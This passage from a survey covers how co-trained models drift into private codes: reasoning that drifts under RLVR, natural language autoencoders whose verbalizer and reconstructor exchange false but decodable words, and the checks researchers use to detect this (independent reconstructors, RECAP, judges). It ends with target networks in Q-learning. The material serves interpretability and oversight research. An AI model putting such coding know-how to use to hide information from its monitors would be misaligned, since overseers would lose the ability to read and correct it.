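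Current models form few partner-specific conventions without weight updates. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) examined models that describe abstract shapes to each other, comparing real pairs with artificial pairs assembled from separate conversations. People shared more wording in the real pairs, a sign that they had settled on names together. Models showed hardly any such difference, and the study attributes most of their agreement to common training data and long descriptions. Training can produce these conventions, and they needn't exclude people. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), researchers trained a model on simulated games between models to communicate more efficiently with people. Over repeated games with abstract shapes, its messages became 29% shorter and success increased by 27%.

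It is still unclear what happens when models train together for much longer and nobody tests them with people. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that their messages could stay grammatical while the working meaning comes to depend on internal states that a reader can't recover. This would be pragmatic drift on a larger scale, but the paper bases its argument on older experiments and doesn't demonstrate the effect in current models. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes holding the vocabulary fixed instead of a partner. Its protocol tests agents on shared events, certifies the words they apply in nearly the same way, and repeats the test later to detect drift. Limiting fine-tuned language models to certified words cut their disagreements by 51%. However, two agents can agree on the meaning of a word that a person would understand differently, so certification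 protects human readers only if people take part in the test.

Drift doesn't require a second agent. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small language models on school mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer. They showed other models part of the written reasoning, without the problem, and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. For two of the three models, reasoning learned through reinforcement was harder to follow than reasoning learned from worked solutions. Even copies trained the same way from different random seeds had more trouble reading each other's reasoning. The third model could already solve many of the problems and showed almost no effect, which suggests that drift arises when a model has to discover new behavior. A frozen dialogue partner would not help here, because the same network writes and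 uses the reasoning.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. But a model can drift and still reason in plain English, because the proof measures drift over the reasoning and the answer together, so becoming more certain of correct answers counts as drift. Sullivan and Koller reply that if only the answers drift, humanlike reasoning on problems people usually get wrong would lead to answers it doesn't support, and its words would no longer mean what they appear to mean.

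## Explanations written by one model and read by another

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the next layer works from these lists. An activation can hold information that never appears in the model's answer, such as a rhyme the model is planning, but nobody can read it directly. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a method for turning activations into English. One network describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description alone. These two networks are again a speaker and a listener, and both learn. A third network, which supplies the activations, stays frozen.

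### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build all three networks from copies of one language model. One pass through the loop goes as follows:

1. The target model, which is frozen, reads a piece of text. The researchers take the activation h from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network, and scale it to length 1.
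2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with h inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes a description z of four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off after the layer that produced h, reads z and outputs a vector of the same size as h.
4. The training program measures how far the rebuilt vector is from h and updates both the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

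The loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors:

L(φ, θ) = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here V is the verbalizer, with parameters φ, and R is the reconstructor, with parameters θ. The verbalizer affects the loss only through the descriptions it writes. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If returning the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and reading the descriptions cuts it to 0.15, the variance explained is 0.7.

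Each training step makes two updates:

reconstructor: θ ← θ − η·∇‖h − R(z)‖²

verbalizer: φ ← φ + α·A(h, z)·∇log V(z|h)

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, predicting the original activations from their descriptions. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because its parameters affect the loss only by changing which words it is likely to sample. Its reward is the negative squared reconstruction error, −‖h − R(z)‖². In the versions for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the advantage A compares each description's reward with those of the rest of the group. If two descriptions lead to errors of 0.2 and 0.4, the update makes the first more probable and the second less probable.

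Within a step, the reconstructor serves as a fixed scorer for the verbalizer, and no gradient passes between the two networks. But the reconstructor then gets slightly better at reading the verbalizer's habits of writing, so those habits earn more reward at the next step. The same cycle gave "Mike has a hat" its extra meaning in the picture game.

### What keeps the descriptions in English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. As in the weather game, the two networks could swap the meanings of words without changing the score. They could also stop using words and exchange strings that only the reconstructor can interpret.

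The first of two safeguards against this is a supervised start. An unmodified copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it was never trained on activations in place of words. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5, a large language model, snippets of text and asked it to list what a model predicting the next word would be "thinking" about. They trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the lists. This training typically brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4 before reinforcement learning began.

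The second safeguard is a KL penalty, which keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it had after its initial supervised training (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). The loop therefore has a second frozen part, an early copy of the verbalizer, but this copy holds only the style of Claude's guesses and cannot check whether a description is true.

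With these safeguards, reinforcement learning raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the text remained English. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled even as the variance explained rose, so a researcher could not have detected the problem from the score alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training would probably produce unreadable codes even with the safeguards, though they have not seen this happen.

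Writing quality declined steadily during the successful runs. Part of the decline may come from the reward, in which the researchers took the logarithm of the reconstruction error. In informal tests without the logarithm, training was slower, but the text was substantially better written at the same variance explained.

The descriptions are still useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning that language well before the model used it. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test in which an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive trained into a model. When the auditor had no access to the model's training data, it succeeded in 12%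 to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in fewer than 3% without them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes. They paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or shuffled their snippets, and gave the altered text to the reconstructor. The variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or word order, but weaker evidence against one that depends on what the words mean. If a verbalizer had learned to write "market" whenever a story took place in a forest, the French version would say "marché", and the reconstructor could still decode it.

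A direct check against the source text, however, found many false claims in the descriptions, and their share stayed roughly flat during training. General claims about a text's theme were right more often than specific ones. For a passage on Korean history, for example, one description named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Anthropic therefore advises reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming important findings by other means.

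### Starting from false descriptions

If the words get their meaning from the supervised start, a bad start should give them bad meanings. Later in 2026, researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using the code Anthropic had released. They changed only what Claude wrote for the supervised start.

In one version, Claude's descriptions all ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 iterations, about 12% of the run. In another version, Claude expressed a love of Carthage within the descriptions. After 200 iterations, only 0.6% of the verbalizer's descriptions still mentioned Carthage. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and words that were the same for every activation took up space without helping the reconstructor.

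The third version, in which Claude had to write statements that were related to the text but completely false, gave a different result. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After training, the researchers applied the verbalizers to 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge each claim. They called a claim plausible if it was true of the text, since nobody knows for certain what the model was "thinking".

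| Supervised start | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The false start barely worsened reconstruction, although 99.3% of the resulting claims were implausible. The normal run is perhaps more worrying, because its share of plausible claims fell by nearly two-thirds while its score improved. Reinforcement learning removed the remarks about Carthage because they carried no information about the activation, but it kept false statements that varied reliably with the text, since those are as useful for reconstruction as true ones.

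This may not involve an elaborate code. Claude's false descriptions nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the final paragraph, which covers that word, contributes most to reconstruction. When the researchers kept only the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, the variance explained still reached 0.67. The false statements may also have followed the themes of the texts closely enough for the reconstructor to learn the pattern. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

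The experiment used only one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own setup for that model. Even the normal verbalizer was much less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, whose claims were plausible 64% of the time for themes and 24% for details. A larger model might therefore depend less on how its training starts. However, the Opus verbalizer was more accurate even though it explained less of the variance (0.61) than the small model's did.

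### Identifying an activation without describing it

A description can be used to rebuild an activation as long as it distinguishes that activation from others. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to locate the activation. An auditor cares about the second half, but the score might not change if that half were deleted or replaced with a false account that identifies roughly the same activation.

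Chalnev independently developed a very similar method. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this as evidence that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear classifiers sorted the same activations into categories better than the descriptions did.

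When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. This seems to count against this view, because it suggests that the reconstructor responds to whether a claim is true. But removing a false claim related to the text also hurt more than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same order would be expected if the reconstructor responded to how close a claim is to the text's subject and true claims were simply the closest. Both trends were noisy, and all the claims were about the text, so the test can't show how the reconstructor treats claims about the model's reasoning.

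Intervening on the target model is a better test of these explanations. In one case, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead. This shows that the description had captured something that influences the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but argue that such an intervention does not settle whether the activation is a belief, a restated instruction or a leaning toward a certain output. They also note that independent checks are hardest to make for hidden goals and deception, where auditors most need them.

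### Private codes and an independent reader

In real text, it is hard to know what an activation contains, so it is hard to tell whether a false claim in an explanation is a mistake or part of a code. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, removed that uncertainty by training small target models on stories built from a template. One template had slots for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, in that order. The target model's activation came from a point between the object and the activity, so it could not contain the activity or the ending.

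Dingeto then trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor on these activations and checked whether each word in a description was true of the story and whether the reconstruction depended on it. To test dependence, Dingeto swapped the word for another of the same type, such as one place for another, and measured how much the reconstruction score fell. The score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

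In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description put her at a market with a mirror but still scored 0.94.

| Word in the description | True? | Fall in the score when swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No | 0.10 |
| mirror | No | 0.11 |
| paint | No | 0.14 |
| shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstructor hardly used the one true word, but it relied on "market", "mirror" and "paint". "Paint" filled the slot for the activity, but the target model had not yet reached the activity, so the word could not have been an attempt to report what the activation held about it. The slot apparently carried other information from the verbalizer to the reconstructor.

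All five runs of the standard method produced false words that the reconstruction depended on. Three of the runs used this template, and two used another about a marketplace. In the affected slots, the share of words that the reconstruction relied on was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share that were true.

Dingeto tested whether these were private codes by replacing the reconstructor with one trained without seeing the verbalizer's output. If "market" carried information about the activation that any competent reader could use, the new reconstructor should have used it too, but it mostly didn't. In the coded slots, the share of words on which the reconstruction depended fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The new reconstructor still relied on the true claims that the original had used, so it was not simply worse at reading. A reconstructor trained on differently phrased descriptions gave nearly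 the same result.

This test is similar to how Wang and colleagues tested their speakers with unfamiliar listeners. It costs less than testing with people and can be run repeatedly during training. But it detects only conventions that the new reader doesn't share. Two reconstructors trained on the same false descriptions could learn the same wrong meanings, so the independent reader also has to learn from accurate text.

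The verbalizer in these runs was first trained on accurate descriptions of the stories, but the codes developed anyway. Training also alternated between fitting the reconstructor and improving the verbalizer, and freezing each network part of the time was evidently not enough to prevent the codes. The supervised start may even have helped them develop, because the descriptions covered the whole story. They taught the verbalizer to name an activity and an ending that it had no way of knowing, which left those words free for other uses.

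It is less clear how common private codes are in natural language autoencoders for real models. Dingeto examined a published one for Qwen2.5-7B and found a different weakness. Its reconstruction score was 0.84, but the score detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the swapping test misses a lot. Paraphrasing lowered the score only to 0.75, but masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. The reconstructor therefore seems to work from the general subject of the description. Most of the specific facts were probably not in the activation to begin with, so the false details in this case look more like padding than a private code.

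### What freezing the target model achieves

Freezing the target does prevent one failure. Dingeto also tried training the target so that its activations moved closer to their own reconstructions. The activations lost the details that the reconstructor had failed to recover, and freshly trained classifiers could no longer find those details either. The target still predicted text as well as before, so its ordinary loss would not have revealed the damage. With the target frozen, the score can improve only by conveying more about the activations as they are.

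But the frozen target determines only what the verbalizer has to convey, while the two networks that are still learning determine the wording. This is like fixing the weather in the weather game and letting both players invent the language. A frozen part can stop co-adaptation only if it helps determine whatever the learning parts might otherwise settle badly. Here that is the wording, which the target can't influence because it never reads the descriptions.

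Freezing the reconstructor after its supervised start would address the choice of words directly, because the verbalizer would have to write what the reconstructor could already interpret. But it would also freeze any errors the reconstructor had learned from Claude's guesses, and the verbalizer could exploit them, as Wang and colleagues' speakers did with a frozen listener. Several independently trained reconstructors would be harder to exploit, but running them all would add computation to a method that already trains two language models at once.

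### Training the target to be readable

Dingeto's own remedy changes the target model before the verbalizer and the reconstructor start learning. The method, RECAP (short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), adds small linear classifiers to the target while it trains. Each reads an activation and predicts a known fact about the text, such as the place in a story or whether a certain word has occurred recently. The target then learns from two losses:

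target loss = language-modeling loss + w · classifiers' loss

where w sets how much the classifiers count. The facts come from the text itself, so they are outside evidence. The classifiers read the activation directly, with no description in between that could carry a code. Once this training ends, the target is frozen as usual and a new verbalizer and reconstructor learn from its activations.

The classifiers and the target still learn together, so they could in principle co-adapt. Dingeto therefore measured success only with probes, small classifiers fitted separately after training. In a larger experiment covering 512 words, most of them rare, the built-in classifiers achieved a low loss by always answering "absent", but the probes showed that the activations had become no easier to read. Giving the rare cases more weight fixed the problem.

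In the template stories, RECAP worked almost perfectly. Probes could recover all the chosen facts, new verbalizers described them correctly nearly every time, and no private codes appeared in any of the five runs. For the story about Mia, the new description correctly included the forest and the compass, and swapping any of the three facts cut the score by about a third. The description still contained an invented ending, but the reconstruction did not depend on it. RECAP raised the target's prediction loss by a negligible 0.001 nats.

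It isn't obvious why the codes disappeared, since the verbalizer and the reconstructor could still have swapped the meanings of two words without penalty. The supervised start may work better when a fact is easy to read from the activation. The verbalizer would then learn the right word from the beginning, and reinforcement learning would be unlikely to change it. That doesn't fully explain why making even one slot readable prevented codes in all of them, when Dingeto had expected the codes to move to the remaining slots. This one-slot result comes from a single template and a single seed.

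The next test used Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, with 64 chosen words. The average cost was 0.010 nats, too small to distinguish from zero across three seeds. With 512 words, it rose to between 0.14 and 0.20 nats. Probes could tell reliably whether the chosen words had occurred, but the verbalizer passed on only part of that information:

| Result on Pythia-160M, 64 words | Ordinary target | RECAP target |
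|---|---|---|
| Stated words that were true | 6% | 44% |
| Words present in the text that the verbalizer stated | 7% | 29% |
| Stated words on which the reconstruction depended | 48% | 78% |

The improvement in truthfulness is large, but more than half of the stated words were still false. The share of words that the reconstruction used still exceeded the share that were true by 33 percentage points, compared with 42 for the ordinary target. RECAP therefore reduced whatever false signals the two networks were exchanging but did not remove them. A probe that found as many of the present words as the verbalizer did was correct about 80% of the time. Dingeto tried several changes, including a larger reconstructor and a direct reward for true statements, but none closed the gap.

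RECAP also has to continue for as long as the target keeps learning. When Dingeto fine-tuned the model without the classifiers, most of the added readability disappeared within 250 steps. Applying the classifiers' loss at every tenth step preserved much of it. A probe that stays frozen while the target trains fails for a different reason: the target changes how it stores information. RECAP can't be added to a model that is already frozen, and it covers only facts that somebody chose in advance, which are unlikely to include a hidden motive. Even a fact that is easy to read may play no part in the model's behavior. Altering the activations that held the chosen facts barely changed what the model did.

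### Checking claims during training

A more direct approach is to give the verbalizer outside evidence about its claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, first showed why the reconstruction score is not enough on its own. They trained 12 natural language autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tested them repeatedly on tasks like those an auditor might face. In the first 100 iterations, every test score improved sharply. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving but some test scores fell. For example, the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and at naming a plausible method behind the model's answer to a mathematics problem. The descriptions may have dropped information that helps an auditor but does little for reconstruction, in favor of information that improves reconstruction more.

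The early gains were real, though, and Qwen3-8B could usually judge an author's age group or native language more accurately from the descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. Stopping early may therefore be one of the easier ways to limit drift, provided that researchers have a test other than the reconstruction score for deciding when to stop.

Bazzani and Mossing then added a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which compared each description with the source text and several likely continuations of it. The verbalizer earned extra reward for accurate claims and lost reward for false ones. When the judge was used throughout training, false claims decreased, mainly because the descriptions became vague. For an announcement of a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary verbalizer wrongly named two other universities, while the verbalizer trained with the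 judge mentioned only an academic event, probably at a university.

Using the judge for only the last 50 iterations worked better. The claims became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer, although the verbalizer became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. The judge could check only claims about the text and what was likely to follow, so it was told to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state.

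## Target networks in value learning

In value learning, the same network can produce both the predictions being trained and the targets they are trained toward, because the targets depend partly on the network's own predictions of future reward. DQN computes its targets with a target network, a frozen copy of the network that keeps the targets fixed for a while.

The target network is an older copy of the live network's estimates, so unlike the frozen listeners and readers in earlier sections, it contains no outside evidence that the live network lacks. The outside evidence in this loop is the reward from the environment. Freezing therefore can't correct the estimates, but it does change how errors pass from one estimate to the next. Sometimes this makes learning converge when it would otherwise diverge, and sometimes it doesn't help.

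### Learning from a later prediction

Suppose an agent moves through a series of states and collects rewards. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is usually a little below 1.

An engineer could wait until the end of a run and fit each prediction to the total that followed. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, doesn't wait. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the method makes this update:

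target = r + γ·V(s′)

V(s) ← V(s) + α·(target − V(s))

Suppose a state has an estimated value of 10, the reward is 1 and the next state has an estimated value of 12. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8. A step size α of 0.1 moves the estimate from 10 to 10.18. Researchers call this bootstrapping because one estimate helps correct another.

Bootstrapping is reasonably safe when the estimates are stored in a table with one entry per state. Correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged, and a full round of exact corrections reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous value. In a neural network, states share parameters, so a correction at s usually also changes the estimate at s′, and therefore the next target.

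Q-learning applies the same idea to actions. Q(s, a) estimates the total reward after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues presented in 2015 in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, uses this target and loss:

y = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), taking the maximum over actions a′

L(θ) = average of (y − Q(s, a; θ))²

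Here θ is the live parameters and θ⁻ the frozen ones. If the game ends at s′, the target is just r. The average is over past moves that DQN draws from a large store called the replay buffer. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the code also puts a stop-gradient on y. DQN periodically copies θ into θ⁻. Methods that train a separate policy alongside the value network often use a moving average of the live parameters instead, with coefficient τ, as do some image encoders. A copy that never changed would be useless, because the live network would only learn to predict one real reward plus the discounted estimates of an untrained network.

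Value learning can become unstable when it combines bootstrapping, function approximation (using shared parameters in place of a table) and off-policy learning, in which the data come from a different policy than the one whose value the network estimates. Sutton and Barto named this combination the deadly triad. Q-learning with a neural network has all three properties. It is off-policy because it learns about the best policy from data that a more exploratory policy gathered.

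### Two states that share one parameter

The smallest example of the triad has a single parameter w. The network's value estimates are w for one state and 2w for another. The agent moves from the first state to the second with no reward, and training uses only this transition. Both true values are zero, so w should fall to zero.

The target for the first state is 0 + γ·2w, and its prediction is w. The live rule, which uses current parameters for both, gives

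w ← w + α(2γw − w) = w·[1 + α(2γ − 1)]

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the factor in brackets is 1.08, so the estimate grows by 8% at every step. Raising the first state's value toward its target raises the target by nearly twice as much. Updating the second state's value would pull w back down, but the data never include that update.

Now freeze a copy w⁻ and fit the live parameter completely before refreshing it. The prediction reaches its target at

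w = 2γw⁻ = 1.8w⁻

So w grows by 80% with every copy. Freezing slows the growth but doesn't stop it. After 100 updates, the live rule has multiplied w by about 2,200, compared with 66 for a copy every 10 updates and 1.8 for a copy every 100. Even with a copy every 100 updates, w grows about 357-fold after 1,000 updates. An engineer who stopped after the first 100 might wrongly conclude that the long period had solved the problem.

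Only w = 0 makes the loss zero here, whereas the weather game had 120 equally good codes. That value is also the right answer, but the updates move w away from it.

The stop-gradient is part of the cause. If the gradient also passed through the target, the rule would reduce ½(1.8w − w)² directly, and each step would shrink w to 1 − 0.64α times its previous value. This is called the residual method. Lee and He (2019) explain in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning* that engineers rarely use it because, when the next state is random, an unbiased gradient needs two independent samples of what follows the same state and action. An agent playing a game normally sees only one.

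### Parameters that learn at different speeds

A target network helps when complete fits would converge but the live rule never gets to finish one. An abstract system with two parameters shows how this can happen. Its correct solution is again zero, and its update is

w ← w − αC(w − Mw⁻)

The matrix M says where a complete fit to the frozen copy's targets would end up, and C says how fast each parameter gets there. Take

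C = diag(10, 1) and M = [[1.5, 1], [−1.75, −1]]

The first parameter learns ten times as fast as the second. If the copy is always current (w⁻ = w), each update multiplies w by I − αC(I − M), where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of C(I − M) are −1.5 ± 2.29i. Since their real part is negative, the error grows for every positive step size. With α = 0.1, it grows by an average of 17% per update.

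If the copy stays frozen until the fit is complete, each round replaces w⁻ with Mw⁻. The eigenvalues of M are 0.25 ± 0.43i, so its spectral radius is 0.5, and in the long run the error halves with each copy on average. Starting from (1, 0), the rounds give (1.5, −1.75), then (0.5, −0.875), then (−0.125, 0). The error more than doubles in the first round, but every three rounds divide it by exactly eight and flip its sign.

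The unequal speeds cause the divergence. The first parameter pushes its own target up by a factor of 1.5, and only the second parameter's response counteracts this, but under the live rule that response is too slow. A frozen copy gives the slower parameter time to catch up before the targets move again. If both parameters learned at the same speed, with C equal to the identity, the live rule would converge for small step sizes.

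The fit doesn't have to be complete. With α = 0.1, the first parameter reaches its fitted value in one update and the second closes a tenth of its remaining gap each time. The period between copies then has these effects:

| Updates between copies | Long-run change in error per update | Updates to cut the error 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (live rule) | +17% | Never |
| 4 | +0.9% | Never |
| 5 | −0.1% | About 5,800 |
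| 10 | −1.9% | About 370 |
| 18 | −2.3% | About 300 |
| 100 | −0.7% | About 1,000 |
| 1,000 | −0.07% | About 10,000 |

A target-network period of 4 is too short, and 5 is barely enough. With a period above 18, the extra updates mostly refine the fit to targets that are already out of date.

### The conditioning account

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, extend this reasoning to neural networks. They treat the k updates between copies as one large update to the target network, which they regard as the network that training really optimizes. With k = 1, this is ordinary temporal-difference learning. As k grows without limit, it becomes fitted policy evaluation, which solves a complete regression problem before each copy. In practice k is between these extremes, so they call the method partially fitted.

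Their main result bounds how much the expected error can grow from one copy to the next:

growth ≤ q·T + (1 + q)·F, where q = |1 − αλ|^(k−1)

T is the largest factor by which one live update can multiply the error, F is the largest factor for a complete fit, and λ is the least favorable curvature of the regression loss. Provided that α suits the curvature, each extra update makes q smaller, so T contributes less to the bound, which falls toward F. In a plotted example with T = 1.5, F = 0.85, α = 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the bound first drops below 1 at k = 28.

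Target networks are said to improve the conditioning of the update, which is how evenly it acts in different directions. Freezing the target gives the slow directions time to converge.

One test of the idea used Baird's counterexample, a small problem from 1995 in which off-policy learning diverges even though every reward is zero. With a step size of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the estimates diverged when the target network changed at every update, and diverged more slowly when it changed every 5 or 10 updates. They converged when it stayed fixed for 500 or more updates at a time.

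The guarantee assumes independent samples, updates that vary smoothly with the parameters, and a regression loss that curves upward throughout the region where training happens. A complete fit must also shrink the error, so F must be below 1. With a fixed step size, the estimates settle into a small region around the solution and keep jittering there. If the step size decays to zero, the target network adds no stability, because the live parameters hardly move between copies and k tiny updates amount to one slightly larger live update.

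The bound can also be too pessimistic. The two-parameter system converges even though a single complete fit can stretch the error by a factor of 2.7, which violates the bound's conditions.

The two-state example contradicts Fellows and colleagues' claim that a suitable regularizer, a term added to the update that vanishes when the two copies agree, can always make the complete fit shrink the error without moving the solution. If the claim were true, tuning α and k would be enough in any problem. But any such term leaves the live rule's upward push of 0.8w in place. If the regularized loss has curvature H and the fit converges, each complete fit multiplies w by 1 + 0.8/H, which is always more than 1.

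### Guarantees for linear value functions

Most other proofs concern linear value functions, which multiply fixed features of a state by learned weights. Lee and He proved that two kinds of target-based learning converge with these functions, one that uses an averaged target and one in which the two copies swap roles. Their proof requires data from the policy under evaluation and step sizes that decay at a suitable rate. Ordinary temporal-difference learning already converges under those conditions, so the result shows that adding a target network does not prevent convergence there. In their simulations, the target-based versions learned more slowly at the very beginning but ended with smaller errors and less variance.

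Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, addressed the full triad, again with linear functions. They added two projections, which keep the parameters within bounds, and ridge regularization, which penalizes large weights. With these additions, several algorithms that could otherwise diverge became convergent, including Q-learning with a changing exploration policy.

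The two-state example shows what the ridge penalty contributes. Adding a penalty of λw² to the squared error changes each complete fit to

w = 1.8w⁻/(1 + λ)

This shrinks once λ exceeds 0.8. However, the penalty generally moves the solution. The solution stays the same here only because the right answer happens to be zero.

Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, asks when a plain target network is enough for stability, without a projection or penalty. Because Q-learning takes a maximum over actions, each policy has its own matrix M, and the update switches matrices whenever the best-looking action changes. The spectral radius of one matrix is therefore no longer enough to determine whether training is stable. Lee uses the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth that any sequence of these matrices could produce. If it is below 1, the error shrinks regardless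 of the order in which the matrices occur.

For one policy, m updates with a frozen target multiply the error by

M + (I − αC)^m·(I − M)

With m = 1, this is the live rule. As m grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving M, the complete fit. This requires a positive step size smaller than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of C. Lee also assumes that no feature is redundant and that the data cover every state and action. The main theorems describe the average update, and extending them to random samples requires a further standard argument about noise.

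Since the live rule and the complete fit can each be stable or unstable, there are four possibilities:

| Live rule | Complete fit | Effect of the copying period |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | Copying every step works, and so do all long enough periods; some in between may fail |
| Unstable | Stable | Freezing for long enough makes learning converge |
| Stable | Unstable | Freezing for too long removes the guarantee |
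| Unstable | Unstable | Only some intermediate period could help |

"Unstable" in this table means that some sequence of policies could make the error grow. A particular run might never follow such a sequence.

A change to the two-state example produces the surprising result in the third row. Suppose the network values the second state at −(5/3)w instead of 2w, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 as before. The target is now −1.5w. Under the live rule, w shrinks by a quarter at each step, because each update also moves the target toward zero, where the two meet. With a frozen target, a complete fit gives w = −1.5w⁻, so the estimate flips sign and grows with every copy. The target stays fixed between copies, so the prediction can overshoot zero. The estimate converges when the copies are up to 15 updates apart and diverges when they are 16 or more apart.

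Averaged copies behave similarly. Lee proves that if the complete fit is stable, learning converges for every sufficiently small positive τ. The guarantee does not extend to τ = 0, where the target never moves. For τ close to 1, the order of the updates matters. If the copy moves after the live update, the system is stable when the live rule is. If the copy moves first, the target lags by a step, and this case needs a separate analysis.

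### Stale targets

Freezing slows learning even when it works. For example, suppose a table of value estimates, all starting at zero, covers a chain of 20 states that ends in a reward. The reward changes the last state's estimate directly. Each earlier state's estimate can change only after the frozen copy includes the next state's new value, so the reward's effect moves back one state per copy. With 1,000 updates between copies, the first state's estimate can't change until 19,000 updates have passed.

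Lee's formulas for tables lead to the same conclusion. When training updates every entry at once and without noise, the live rule multiplies the worst-case error by 1 − α(1 − γ) per update, and a period of m updates with a frozen target multiplies it by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)^m. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, 100 live updates reduce the error to 37% of its starting size, while 100 updates with a frozen target reduce it only to 90%. The live rule was already stable in this setting, so freezing only slows learning.

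Real samples are noisy, however, and this gives longer periods a use even in a table. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, start from a simple bound:

expected error after a copy ≤ γ·(error before) + (error of the fit)

Early in training the first term is large, and a rough fit does little damage. Near the solution it becomes small, and the noise left by a short fit dominates. The copying period should therefore grow during training. They prove that any constant period wastes samples by a logarithmic factor, and that lengthening the period geometrically avoids the waste. Their schedule multiplies it by γ^(−2/3) at each copy. With γ = 0.99, the period would double about every 103 copies. (They call the number of updates between copies the "target update frequency", so a higher frequency in their paper means less frequent copying.)

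The proof applies to value functions stored as tables, and it assumes bounded rewards and a minimum chance of visiting every state and action. Weissmann and colleagues also tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, using DQN with plain gradient descent. In Lunar Lander and a small grid world, runs with a short constant period sometimes failed entirely, those with a medium one learned quickly and then stalled, and those with a long one learned slowly but succeeded. Increasing the period during training helped runs that started with a short one succeed and didn't hurt those that started with a long one.

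*Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this conflict the stability-recency trade-off and addresses it without changing the copying schedule. The method prioritizes updates where the live and frozen networks give similar estimates, since a stale target does little harm there.

### How often deep networks diverge

In deep networks, divergence seems to be rarer than the small examples suggest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) tested deep Q-learning on games whose true values had to lie between −100 and 100. Many runs produced estimates outside that range, some of them extremely unrealistic. But no estimates grew without bound, and in many runs they rose sharply early on and then fell back to plausible sizes. Instability in deep Q-learning therefore more often means long periods of bad estimates than divergence.

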